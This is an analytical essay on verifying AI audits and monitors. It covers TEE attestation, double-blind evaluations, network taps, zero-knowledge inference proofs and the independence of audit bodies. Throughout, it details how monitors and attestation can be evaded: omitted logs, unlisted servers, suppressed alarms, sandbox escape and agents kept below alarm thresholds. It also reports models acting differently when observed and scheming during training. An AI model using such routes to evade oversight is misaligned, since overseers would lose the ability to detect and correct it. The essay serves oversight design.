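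In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a similar test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The nonprofit AVERI tested it with unused prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The aim was to hide the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

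The test in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) ran in a confidential VM on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, software that holds each side's code and data in the VM and runs nothing until both sides approve. Each side may hide parts of its code from the other as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

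OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial run by Anthropic and the UK's AISI that used public substitutes for the secret material, including GPT-2, then five years old. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect a real commercial model and real secret questions at the same time.

Google owned the model and controlled the hardware. Whoever launches the VM can switch it off, and Trask and colleagues don't say who launched it. They report three departures from their design. First, Gemini relied on proprietary functions, so outsiders could not inspect all of its code or check it against the list, which AVERI accepted. Second, the source code of the VM's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the finished build because private signing keys go into it. Third, Google's own services signed and verified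 the attestation.

TEEs normally let a customer use a cloud provider without trusting it, because the provider would need the chip maker's help to cheat. In the pilot, the cloud provider belonged to Google, the company under test, and also checked the attestation. Google might therefore have been able to get the prompts without Intel's or NVIDIA's help. Isaac and colleagues claim more than the set-up supports when they write that Google "cannot see" the prompts. The set-up does protect well against accidents, such as test questions ending up in training data, and Trask and colleagues give accidental leaks as a main reason for the work.

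The evaluators also had to trust Google about which model it had loaded. Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the weights in the VM were the ones Google serves to the public. Schnabl and colleagues' design would allow this check because customers could compare hashes.

People still judged the results and delivered them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded its results, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score. Legal work and code review took more effort than the computing. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they take from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements.

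They also speculate about testing far more capable models this way. They suggest that if such a model altered its own weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the VM would halt immediately. This is doubtful, because a measurement taken at start-up misses later changes in memory, and attestation alone doesn't stop a program.

Every project so far has built its own protocol. *Cove*, a framework from 2026, instead offers reusable parts for combining attested steps into longer audits. These audits can involve several parties who don't trust each other, each with private weights, code or data. The framework can express confidential benchmarks, use of a model with attested capabilities, and two parties verifying each other's capabilities. Its open-source version runs on Intel TDX, and the researchers have demonstrated it on a confidential benchmark. A chain of attested steps can show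 that each step received what the last one produced, but not that the material entering the first step was true.

### When the organisation supplies the evidence

A monitor reads transcripts, training logs and records of computer use, all of which the host organisation produces. Auditor-in-a-box, an open-source prototype from 2026, was built for this situation. It runs an openly available language model in a TEE to answer questions about private data, following a plan that both parties have signed and neither can change without the other's signature. The plan lists the inputs, all code and prompts, and what the TEE may release at the end. Each party encrypts its data so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

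The plan can end with a few lines of ordinary code that release only a yes or a no. At most one bit then leaves the TEE per run, whatever the language model did before. A laboratory could let an outsider ask every week whether it trains its models on their own reasoning, and reveal no more than 52 bits a year.

Suppose the laboratory did this kind of training on Tuesday but leaves Tuesday's configuration file out of its submission. The model correctly finds nothing in the remaining files, so the TEE signs a "no", and the attestation is valid.

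One reader of the proposal argued that submitted data is too easy to doctor, so the auditor program should connect to the data centre and make many queries of its own.

A laboratory can deceive an auditor program more easily if it chooses the records the program sees. Suppose it has 100,000 records of computing jobs and has falsified 1% of them to hide a project. If it submits the records as a file, it can take its time preparing that file, knowing what the audit plan checks. If the program instead picks 300 records at random and compares each with a second source, such as storage logs, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To avoid detection reliably, the laboratory would have to falsify every related system consistently.

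But the calculation assumes that the second source's records are genuine. The laboratory runs the job scheduler, the storage system and probably the power meters, and could easily program any of them to return false records. If it derives the storage logs from the falsified job records, all 300 comparisons will match. The laboratory can also learn from the queries what the auditor is looking for, and it would have to let an outside program into its internal systems, which many companies would refuse.

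It would help to make the laboratory commit to its records before it knows which ones the auditor will choose. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes one component of such a scheme, in which the TEE signs a hash of each private input. The hash keeps the content secret but fixes what the model read. If the laboratory had to publish hashes of its logs every night, it couldn't alter Tuesday's log after the auditor asked for it on Friday, although it could still have written a false log on Tuesday.

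An auditor gets better evidence by collecting material as it arises than by relying on submitted files or queries. In Airlock, all of an agent's traffic must pass through a supervisor, which reads the messages themselves instead of the laboratory's later account of them. It is much harder to feed false data to an inline auditor like this, as long as the agent really is connected to it.

### Servers that are not on the list

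Suppose the laboratory gives the audit body a list of 10,000 servers. The audit body inspects them and registers their chips, and every server runs the approved monitor and answers a fresh challenge correctly. The laboratory also has 400 servers in another building that are not on the list and have no monitor.

An audit body can record a 100% pass rate without knowing its coverage, because it doesn't know how many servers exist. If 400 of a laboratory's servers are missing from the audit body's list, and these are about 4% of the total, the monitor covers about 96% of servers. But coverage should be judged by the share of relevant activity, and if the laboratory runs its riskiest project on the missing 400, the monitor misses all of it. Surprise checks on randomly chosen servers don't help, because the audit body chooses them from the same list. The monitor would also miss activity in an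 unmonitored second VM on a listed server.

The auditor-in-a-box design distinguishes between a *positive commitment*, which is proof that a certain check ran, and a *negative commitment*, which is proof that nothing relevant ran outside the check. Attestation can supply the first but not the second, because a negative commitment covers every other machine the laboratory has, and a chip can't prove what ran on machines it isn't connected to.

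Model tests also need a negative commitment, in this case that no results were withheld. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and then published the best scorer. MINT Research identifies the laboratory as Meta. If the leaderboard had used attestation, all 27 scores could have had valid proofs, and the published score would have looked just as impressive. Logging tests when they start would expose missing results, but not for tests left out of the log.

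A finished model's score also reflects only one point in its development. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and sometimes vanish before release. Even a flawless attested test of the final version could miss them. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions and the training data as well.

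#### Proving that a monitor does not read too much

A customer may worry that an AI company monitors too much. The company has good reason to look for attempts to make weapons, but someone could change the prompt so that the same software searches conversations for political opinions. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* addresses this problem with a plan, signed by both the company and the customer, that sets out what the monitor may look for. The TEE doesn't evaluate questions outside that scope, and any change to the scope needs new signatures from both.

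A scoped monitor is mainly useful for customers who want *zero data retention*, under which the company keeps none of their conversations. A filter can then check only one request at a time, and may miss a dangerous project spread over many harmless-looking requests. The company could instead keep the conversations encrypted under a key that only the TEE holds, and the monitor could search them for the agreed patterns. This is no longer zero retention, since the stored conversations might leak if the TEE's security failed.

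The paper claims that customers can verify that the company's monitoring stays within the agreed scope. They can verify this for monitoring inside the TEE, but that doesn't prove that no other monitor reads their messages. The company's model has to read a message to answer it, and unless the model also runs in a TEE, the company could copy the message at that point and give it to a second monitor that nobody agreed to.

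#### How close an audit body can get to a negative commitment

A person can verify some of what the chip can't. In the arrangement proposed for auditor-in-a-box, an outside evaluator, such as a METR employee, would work inside the laboratory with access to its data and some of its code. The evaluator would work out which questions are worth asking and turn them into automatic checks, then return later to confirm that each check is still connected to the laboratory's real systems and to look for new questions.

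The designers say the audit body then has both commitments, because its evaluator had access to the whole system. But the negative commitment depends on what a visitor could find on the day of the visit. The laboratory could open a new cluster the following week, or a visitor who sees only part of the code could miss a cluster that already exists. Frequent, unannounced visits would make both less likely.

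A laboratory can guard against a misbehaving agent by setting up its network so that models answer only requests that arrive through a monitored gateway. An agent that escapes its sandbox then can't use those models unmonitored unless it steals the weights or breaks the gateway. The gateway doesn't restrain the laboratory itself, which has copies of the weights and can load them onto any suitable server. To find such a server, the audit body needs evidence from outside the laboratory's own chips.

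### A proven guardrail can still be a bad one

Attestation can prove which monitor is running, but not how well it works. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* is an unusually clear example because it also measures the accuracy of the program it can prove is running.

The design is for someone who uses an agent run by a stranger. The stranger claims to have installed a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent receives and produces, but the user can't check. The stranger therefore loads an open-source guardrail into a TEE, inside a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's messages and tool calls. The stranger loads the private agent afterwards, so its instructions stay secret. The TEE then signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the user's question and the agent's answer.

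The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves. Answers and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, with an average of 34%. In one test, the time for an answer rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Signing took another tenth of a second, and a user could verify the signature in 5 milliseconds. The delay is tolerable for someone chatting with an agent. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the usual price of about one cent, mainly because an enclave must keep everything in memory and so needs a larger machine.

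The proof also resisted simple forgery. The researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification caught every change. They did not try to attack the TEE.

One of the guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. A user could therefore hold valid proof that the guardrail had checked an answer, even though the guardrail misses nearly half of unsafe messages. The researchers warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer can study the public code for ways around the guardrail. More generally, the material that an AI auditor reads can mislead it.

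The experiment's attestation also didn't prove which models were running. Llama Guard, which supplied the judgements, and GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, both ran on outside services rather than inside the TEE. The measurement covered the wrapper that sent requests to those services but not the models themselves, so a user had to trust the services to run the models they advertised.

*Agentic Witnessing* offers a choice between these arrangements. Its auditor reads a private dataset and answers true-or-false questions about it. In one mode, a small open model runs entirely inside the TEE. In the other, the auditor sends requests to a more capable model at an outside company, which then sees some of the private data. The small model gives better privacy and stronger evidence of which model is running, but its answers may be less reliable. TEEs that include a GPU reduce this trade-off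 because they can run larger models, but Trask and colleagues' pilot used only one GPU, and they expect the largest models to need clusters.

An audit body can test a monitor's judgement by planting known sabotage in a set of transcripts and counting how often the monitor raises an alarm. Attestation can then show that the laboratory runs the exact version that was tested. The result still covers only the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought of.

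#### Appeals

A one-bit verdict protects the laboratory's secrets, but an alarm without reasons gives the audit body no way to tell whether the AI auditor found a real violation or made a mistake. Auditor-in-a-box therefore includes an appeal. After an alarm, the laboratory has a limited time to supply more context or propose another question whose answer would clear it. The TEE evaluates the appeal under prompts that both parties have signed, which prevents the laboratory from using it to smuggle data out and the audit body from using it to widen the inquiry.

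A dishonest laboratory might keep resubmitting slightly different evidence until the model accepted it. The designers propose a public list of every appeal, successful or not, with a brief note on what changed. An honest laboratory would have an occasional correction on the list, but repeated failures would look suspicious.

The designers are too optimistic in arguing that a wrongly accused party will always have some evidence that clears it. A laboratory may not have kept the relevant record, and it may be very hard to prove that something never happened. Appeals therefore may not remove all the false alarms, although the designers rely on this when they conclude that the monitor can be set to raise alarms readily. Appeals also do not correct missed violations, because nobody appeals them, so a laboratory with a lenient monitor would have a clean record and no appeals. A more sensitive monitor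 would miss fewer violations but lead to more appeals, which someone has to handle.

### Getting the verdict out

A monitor's correct verdict may never reach the audit body. The monitor can encrypt its alarm so that the host organisation can't read or alter it, but the host controls the network and can discard the message. If the monitor sends a message only when something is wrong, the host can recognise an alarm without decrypting it. The host would then discard it, and the audit body would assume that all was well.

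A regular all-clear solves much of this. At fixed intervals, say once an hour, the monitor sends a signed message confirming that it has found no violations. Each message has the same length and includes a number that increases by one each time, so the laboratory can't replay an old one. The monitor withholds the message if it finds a violation, and should also do so if it detects that it has stopped receiving data. The audit body treats a missing or invalid message as an alarm, whether the cause is a violation, a blocked connection, or tampering with the monitor.

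An hourly message that either arrives or doesn't reveals at most 24 bits a day. That should make it easier for a laboratory to accept an auditor program that reads its most sensitive work and reports to an outsider. A dishonest monitor could still leak more through the message's signature, because many signature methods include a random number that can hide extra information. Methods without that number avoid the problem.

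Treating every missing message as a warning sign produces false alarms. With 10,000 servers, the audit body expects 240,000 messages a day. If one in 10,000 gets lost for innocent reasons, 24 go missing daily. If each server also restarts once a month and misses a message each time, that adds more than 300 a day. No audit body could investigate all of these, and a laboratory that wanted to hide something could pass off a deliberate interruption as a restart.

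The audit body could wait for three missed messages in a row before it acts. That would remove most false alarms, but it would also let a laboratory switch a monitor off for almost three hours at a time. The laboratory could announce its maintenance in advance, which would make unexplained gaps easier to notice but also give it a convenient time to misbehave. Sending one message for a whole building would mean fewer messages, but a single fault could then stop reports from thousands of monitors, and the machine that combines their messages would also need auditing.

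Stopping the agents whenever their monitor stops is safer, because they are then inactive during any gap in its messages. The monitor could hold the password that the agents need to reach their model, and renew it every hour. A restart would then lose some work but wouldn't leave agents unsupervised. However, anyone who can crash the monitor, including an agent, can also halt the laboratory's work.

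This works against agents because the laboratory wants them stopped. If the laboratory itself is misbehaving, it can give its agents another password or another copy of the model. The audit body then needs a penalty that takes effect outside the laboratory's machines, such as a regulator's permission that lapses after too many unexplained gaps, or an inspector who arrives the same day to examine the servers that stopped reporting.

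## Checks that do not rely on the organisation's chips

An inspector needs evidence besides the chips' signed reports, because the laboratory may be able to forge those reports. Ideally, the evidence of which program ran would hold even if neither the processors in the building nor the companies that designed them could be trusted. The audit body can get closer to this by recording the data that passes along the cables between machines, repeating a computation on its own hardware, requiring a mathematical proof of the result, or counting the machines.

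### Recording the traffic first and asking questions later

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, combines several of these methods. The draft is about a treaty between rival states such as the United States and China, each of which assumes that the other's chips are hostile. A laboratory and its audit body could use the same design. If the laboratory's monitor runs on a group of servers with one network link to the outside, the procedure would go as follows:

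1. The audit body puts a tap on the link. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends a copy of the light to a small device with fixed circuits and no software.
2. The device hashes the traffic a few packets at a time, without interpreting it, and immediately sends the signed hashes to both parties.
3. The laboratory hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the device sent out nothing else. It keeps the traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
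4. Days or months later, the audit body picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
5. The laboratory feeds that traffic into a guarded room in its own data centre. The room holds at least three computers, one each from the laboratory, the audit body and a third party. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the declared model on the same input, and compares the output with the recorded one.
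6. The computers screen the content for violations and compare verdicts. They release a short result only if they agree.

The laboratory can't tailor its records to the question, because the audit body already has the hashes when it decides what to ask about. The tap's hashes cover the traffic itself, unlike a nightly hash of the laboratory's own logs.

This procedure could expose the engineer's altered monitor, which skips every agent on one project. The recorded traffic would show a transcript from that project going in and no alarm coming out. The computers in the guarded room would then run the approved version on the same transcript, and it would raise an alarm. But if the laboratory never sent the transcript to the monitor, there would be nothing to replay. The audit body therefore also needs taps on the servers that run the agents, to check whether each agent's activity reached the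 monitor.

A laboratory can fail a check without having cheated. If it can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed outright. But if the replay gives a different output, the laboratory may have made a false declaration or the equipment may be faulty. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate, since a cheat could otherwise blame every anomaly on a malfunction.

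### What the two sides still have to trust

Cankaya advises against trying to build an advanced chip that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

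In this design, each party needs to trust only its own computer. If the laboratory's computer gives a false "all clear", its result will not match the audit body's, and nothing leaves the room. If the audit body's computer adds secrets to its output, the laboratory can detect the extra data because a splitter gives it a copy of everything that leaves. The laboratory also retransmits each outgoing signal with its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. Another splitter lets the audit body confirm that the laboratory forwarded the result unchanged.

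The audit body can't build its own GPU, so it has to rerun large models on commercial ones. It can send the GPU the input through a small, simple computer that it trusts, which withholds the output the laboratory claims. A compromised GPU then can't just copy that output. This safeguard is good but not perfect, because the laboratory may have written part of the input and could hide the output there.

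Both parties still have to trust the installation. The scheme fails if a second cable bypasses the tap, or if the servers can send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it more realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. The design also needs guards, cameras and a record of everyone who touches the equipment. It therefore relies on trust in people and buildings instead of chips, which is a problem if the laboratory employs the guards.

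A laboratory might also run a second model on a tapped server and keep the results on it. To limit this, the audit body could fill the server's spare memory with random data and request randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server would add one or two microseconds. Filling a group of servers takes tens of minutes, or hours if the audit body includes their disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

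Many of the parts exist, such as the 60 commercial devices that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses to record its network traffic, but nobody has built the whole system. Some parts still need development, including a fixed-circuit device that removes hidden signals from packets. Monitoring a training run would require taps around the whole cluster or on internal links that carry far more data. The draft calls for installation within weeks or months, at under 10% and ideally under 1% of the cost of the monitored hardware, but these are goals, not measured results.

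### Why two honest runs can differ

A replay should give the same answer as the original, but computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can depend on how many requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but one may occasionally change which token the model picks, which can change every later token.

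One solution is to repeat the additions in their original order. To do this, the laboratory has to record the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model is running. Cankaya has reproduced a 4-billion-parameter model's arithmetic exactly in this way, using software that emulates the original hardware's rounding. The emulator is a proof of concept and still needs to be made faster.

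The alternative is to tolerate small differences, as *DiFR* (2025) does. As Cankaya describes it, the checker feeds the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text again, and tests statistically whether the declared model produced it. A tolerant check may reject an honest run or accept a substituted model that is similar enough to the approved one.

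*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports how often a cryptographic check on ordinary, inexact model runs wrongly rejects honest work. The check rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix arithmetic from five models, so the true rate is probably below about 1.6 per million blocks. That could still be too high for long replies, because if a reply involved 10,000 blocks, up to 1.6% of honest replies might fail. There is weaker evidence on how often the check misses cheating. Song reports that the system caught all 14 forms of cheating in its tests, but a laboratory could look for one that was not tested.

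Small differences matter less when a monitor gives a score than when it writes a long explanation. If the monitor raises an alarm at 0.5, a change from 0.92 to 0.91 is harmless, but a change from 0.501 to 0.499 means no alarm is raised. The audit body should therefore compare the scores as well as the alarms.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the laboratory prove that a particular model turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the model's weights. The laboratory first publishes a hash that commits it to the weights. It then runs the model and commits to the intermediate numbers as well. Every step must satisfy an equation, for instance that two numbers multiply to give a third. The proof combines billions of these equations into a few by multiplying them by random numbers that the laboratory can't choose. If even one original equation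 is false, the combined ones will almost certainly be false too. The audit body needs to check only the combined equations and a small sample of the committed values.

The laboratory can compute the proof on its own GPUs, because a compromised chip does not make a false statement easier to prove. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰³ for one system of this general type. The audit body checks the proof on its own computer, without the weights. Random numbers mixed into the proof prevent the sampled values from revealing the weights. The guarantee depends on hash functions and the checking software, but not on the laboratory's hardware or its vendor.

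Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called them infeasible at that scale in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second. The table compares it with Sable, using figures from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

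| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
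| Time to check a proof on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a widely used program for running models and Sable's baseline is its own program. Sable proves a whole reply for 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. It can cover every token, but the test is then looser than checking whether the model would have picked each one.

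Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but changes some of the answers. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A company might not want to change its commercial product in this way, but an audit body has more freedom with a monitor because it can test and approve the whole-number version from the start. Long transcripts are a harder problem. The agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in were often millions of tokens long, so a monitor would have to read them in short pieces and might miss sabotage spread over several pieces.

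*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that proves less, because it checks only part of the arithmetic. The prover commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along one path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds for its proof. The method also reveals some of the weights to the audit body.

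Even a perfect proof shows only what verdict the approved monitor gives on a particular transcript. The laboratory could produce the proof for the audit body while using a different program to supervise its agents. Taps reduce this risk because the traffic they record shows which verdict the monitor sent at the time. Cankaya would replace the guarded room with proofs once they take little enough computation to produce, but would keep the taps.

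### How many machines to check

All these checks are too expensive to apply to everything, so the audit body has to take samples. Suppose a share *f* of the laboratory's machines runs a substituted monitor. As with the falsified job records, the chance that *k* independent random checks find at least one is 1 minus the chance that they all miss:

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

| Share of machines with a substituted monitor | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
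|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The size of the fleet hardly affects these figures as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. But a laboratory that wants to hide one small project may need to alter only one machine. With 10,000 machines, 300 random checks would have a 3% chance of including it. If the audit body drew a new sample every day and the machine stayed altered, the chance of having checked it at least once would rise to about 60% after 30 days and 95% after 100.

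A modest chance of detection can deter cheating. Cankaya cites a principle from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. With a 26% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be about four times the gain.

The formula holds only if the audit body has a complete list of machines, since it can't select an unlisted one. The laboratory must also be unable to predict which machines the audit body will select. The audit body should draw the sample itself, after the laboratory has committed to its records, and an inspector should reach the machine before anyone can restore the approved monitor.

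The third assumption is that a check always detects a substitution. If it detects only half of them, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a substitution on 1% of machines, instead of 95%. False alarms also matter, because a check that wrongly flags 1% of honest machines would produce about three false alarms in 300 checks. That is as many as the genuine detections expected if 1% of machines were altered and the check caught every one.

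By the same arithmetic, proving only a random sample of replies makes cryptographic proofs more affordable. At the speed Solberg reports, one GPU could prove about 930 replies of 4,096 tokens a day for roughly $60. If the audit body picked the sample and every proof passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.32% of the day's replies came from a substituted model. At that rate, though, Sable would reveal the monitor's weights in about three weeks, so a secret monitor would need a proof system that hides them. Cankaya makes a similar calculation for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. Even with an older, slower proof system, 100 GPUs could check enough requests to rule out substitution in more than 0.028% of them.

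### Finding machines that are not on the list

To find the laboratory's 400 unlisted servers in another building, the audit body needs evidence about buildings, electricity and purchases.

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they count a company's stock. They look in the warehouse for items picked from the records, and in the records for items picked from the warehouse. The second test can find goods that the company left out of its records. In a data centre, an inspector could pick rack positions at random and compare the serial numbers with the list. If the 400 servers stood among the 10,000 listed ones, 75 such checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector should also trace some network cables and power feeds, because a hidden machine needs both.

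Seals help keep the list accurate between visits. An inspector can put numbered seals on server cases, cable joints and unused network ports, then check later whether anyone has opened them. Seals can't reveal a machine that the inspector never found. A well-funded laboratory could also practise on copies until it could open and replace a seal without leaving a trace. Cankaya therefore treats seals as extra protection and relies mainly on guarding the site.

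Power records can point to buildings that the inspector doesn't know about. A server with eight GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 400 servers would need about 4 megawatts, plus cooling. An electricity connection of that size to a building with no listed servers would be suspicious. But if the servers shared a site with the 10,000 others, they would add only about 4% to a load of 100 megawatts, and ordinary changes in workload could hide the increase. The audit body should get the figures from the electricity company rather than from the laboratory's own meters. Power from generators on the site wouldn't appear in those figures, although fuel deliveries might reveal the generators.

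Sales records offer another check. A chip maker or server supplier could tell the audit body how many accelerators the laboratory bought, and the inspector could ask to see them all. The count would miss second-hand chips and computing that the laboratory rented through another company. Small clusters are the hardest to find by any of these methods, and one may be enough to run a finished model without its monitor.

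### How the methods compare with attestation

| Method | Cost | Speed | Readiness in late 2026 | What the audit body still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Low, on processors that support it | Seconds | On sale | The chip, its maker, and whoever has physical access to it |
| Network taps with re-computation | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware; no measured figure | Hashes at once, verdicts after a later challenge | Working draft; many parts exist | Its own computer, the installation, the guards and the list of sites |
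| Cryptographic proofs of inference | About 40 to 95 times the GPU time of each reply proved | Seconds to minutes to prove, about 20 seconds to check | Research prototypes | The cryptography, the checking software, and that the laboratory used the proved verdict |
| Random checks of machines | Proportional to the number of checks | Hours to days | Usable now if the laboratory gives access | The list of machines and the accuracy of each check |
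| Physical inspection, seals and power records | Staff, travel and access to outside records | Days to weeks | Usable now | The inspectors, the outside records, and that no site is missing |

Attestation is the only one of these methods that can identify the program on every listed machine every hour with little overhead. The audit body could use it across the whole fleet and keep the slower methods for random samples. A laboratory that forged its attestations would then also have to pass inspections and replays it couldn't predict.

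## Whether an auditor housed by the organisation can be independent

Replays and surprise inspections help only if the audit body wants to find problems and is free to report them. An audit body that fears losing its contract may accept a weak explanation for a failed replay, even when it has strong technical evidence. Its independence depends on who holds five powers.

| Power | What the laboratory could do with it |
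|---|---|
| Choosing and paying the audit body | Hire a lenient one, or drop one that reported a violation |
| Writing the rules that the auditor program enforces | Exempt a project |
| Receiving the alerts | Ignore an alarm, or keep it from the public |
| Approving updates | Install a more lenient version, or refuse a stricter one |
| Stopping the auditor program | Switch it off before a risky experiment |

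Different parties can hold different powers over an auditor, so its independence is a matter of degree. A laboratory may have good reason to keep the power to switch the auditor off, because if a fault makes it block every agent in the company, someone on site has to be able to stop it. Switching it off does little harm if the audit body learns of it at once and can demand an explanation.

A tamper-resistant monitor is not necessarily independent. Suppose a laboratory builds a monitor that nobody can alter, and every attestation is genuine. The laboratory also wrote the monitor's rules, and one rule tells it to skip all agents on a certain project. In the earlier example, attestation exposed a similar exemption that an engineer had secretly added, because an outside body had approved a version without it. Here the approved version contains the exemption, so attestation only confirms that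 the monitor is skipping those agents as instructed.

Now suppose a government chooses and pays an inspector, who sets her own questions and publishes what she likes. The laboratory can't dismiss her, but she works from logs it gives her. If it deletes the entries for the project, she will honestly report that she found nothing. Attested logging would help her, but it wouldn't fix the tamper-proof monitor, which needs someone else to write its rules.

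### Can hardware take the place of an institution?

If hardware and cryptography became good enough, a company might argue that it no longer needed an independent audit body. The argument would go like this:

1. Outsiders want an independent audit body because they can't rely on the company's word.
2. Hardware and cryptography can prove which program ran, on what data and with what result.
3. Everyone concerned can agree on the program and its rules in advance.
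4. The result reaches people who will act on it.
5. Nobody then has to rely on the company's word, so an independent audit body adds nothing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) comes close to this view in one passage. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, mostly argues for outside auditors with deep access to AI companies. But it also suggests that a company could publish a zero-knowledge proof as a certificate, "avoiding the need for an independent auditor or trusted third party".

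The argument has a lot in its favour. An audit body is one more party the public has to trust, and auditors can be careless or too friendly with the people they audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors who work inside a company get a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and soon become almost friends with the people they should criticise. A program with a fixed measurement doesn't have this weakness. It can also read model weights and private transcripts without any outsider seeing them, which removes one of a company's best reasons for refusing an audit.

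A program can also keep checking, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. A program that reads an agent's ordinary work may also get a more natural sample of its behaviour than an evaluator does. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model when it doesn't think it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that such sampling doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems.

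His reply points to the problem with the first premise. An audit body decides what to look for, as well as checking whether a company is telling the truth. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. A program that everyone approved in January will still run the same checks in June. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, since it proves only a statement that someone specified beforehand.

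The second premise also has weaknesses. An owner may be able to forge attestations from its own servers, and even a genuine attestation covers only the data that the program received.

The third premise, agreement in advance, is realistic for simple limits such as a cap on the computation in a training run. Agreement is much harder to reach for sabotage, because someone has to choose how suspicious a transcript must be before the monitor raises an alarm. A laboratory that has to deal with the false alarms will prefer a higher threshold than outsiders who would be harmed by a missed attack. Better chips would not resolve that disagreement. The laboratory can also train its agents to stay just below whatever threshold is chosen.

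The fourth premise depends on an unstated assumption that an institution exists to oversee the laboratory. If a monitor stops reporting for three hours, somebody must decide whether the laboratory's explanation is good enough and have the authority to send an inspector if it isn't.

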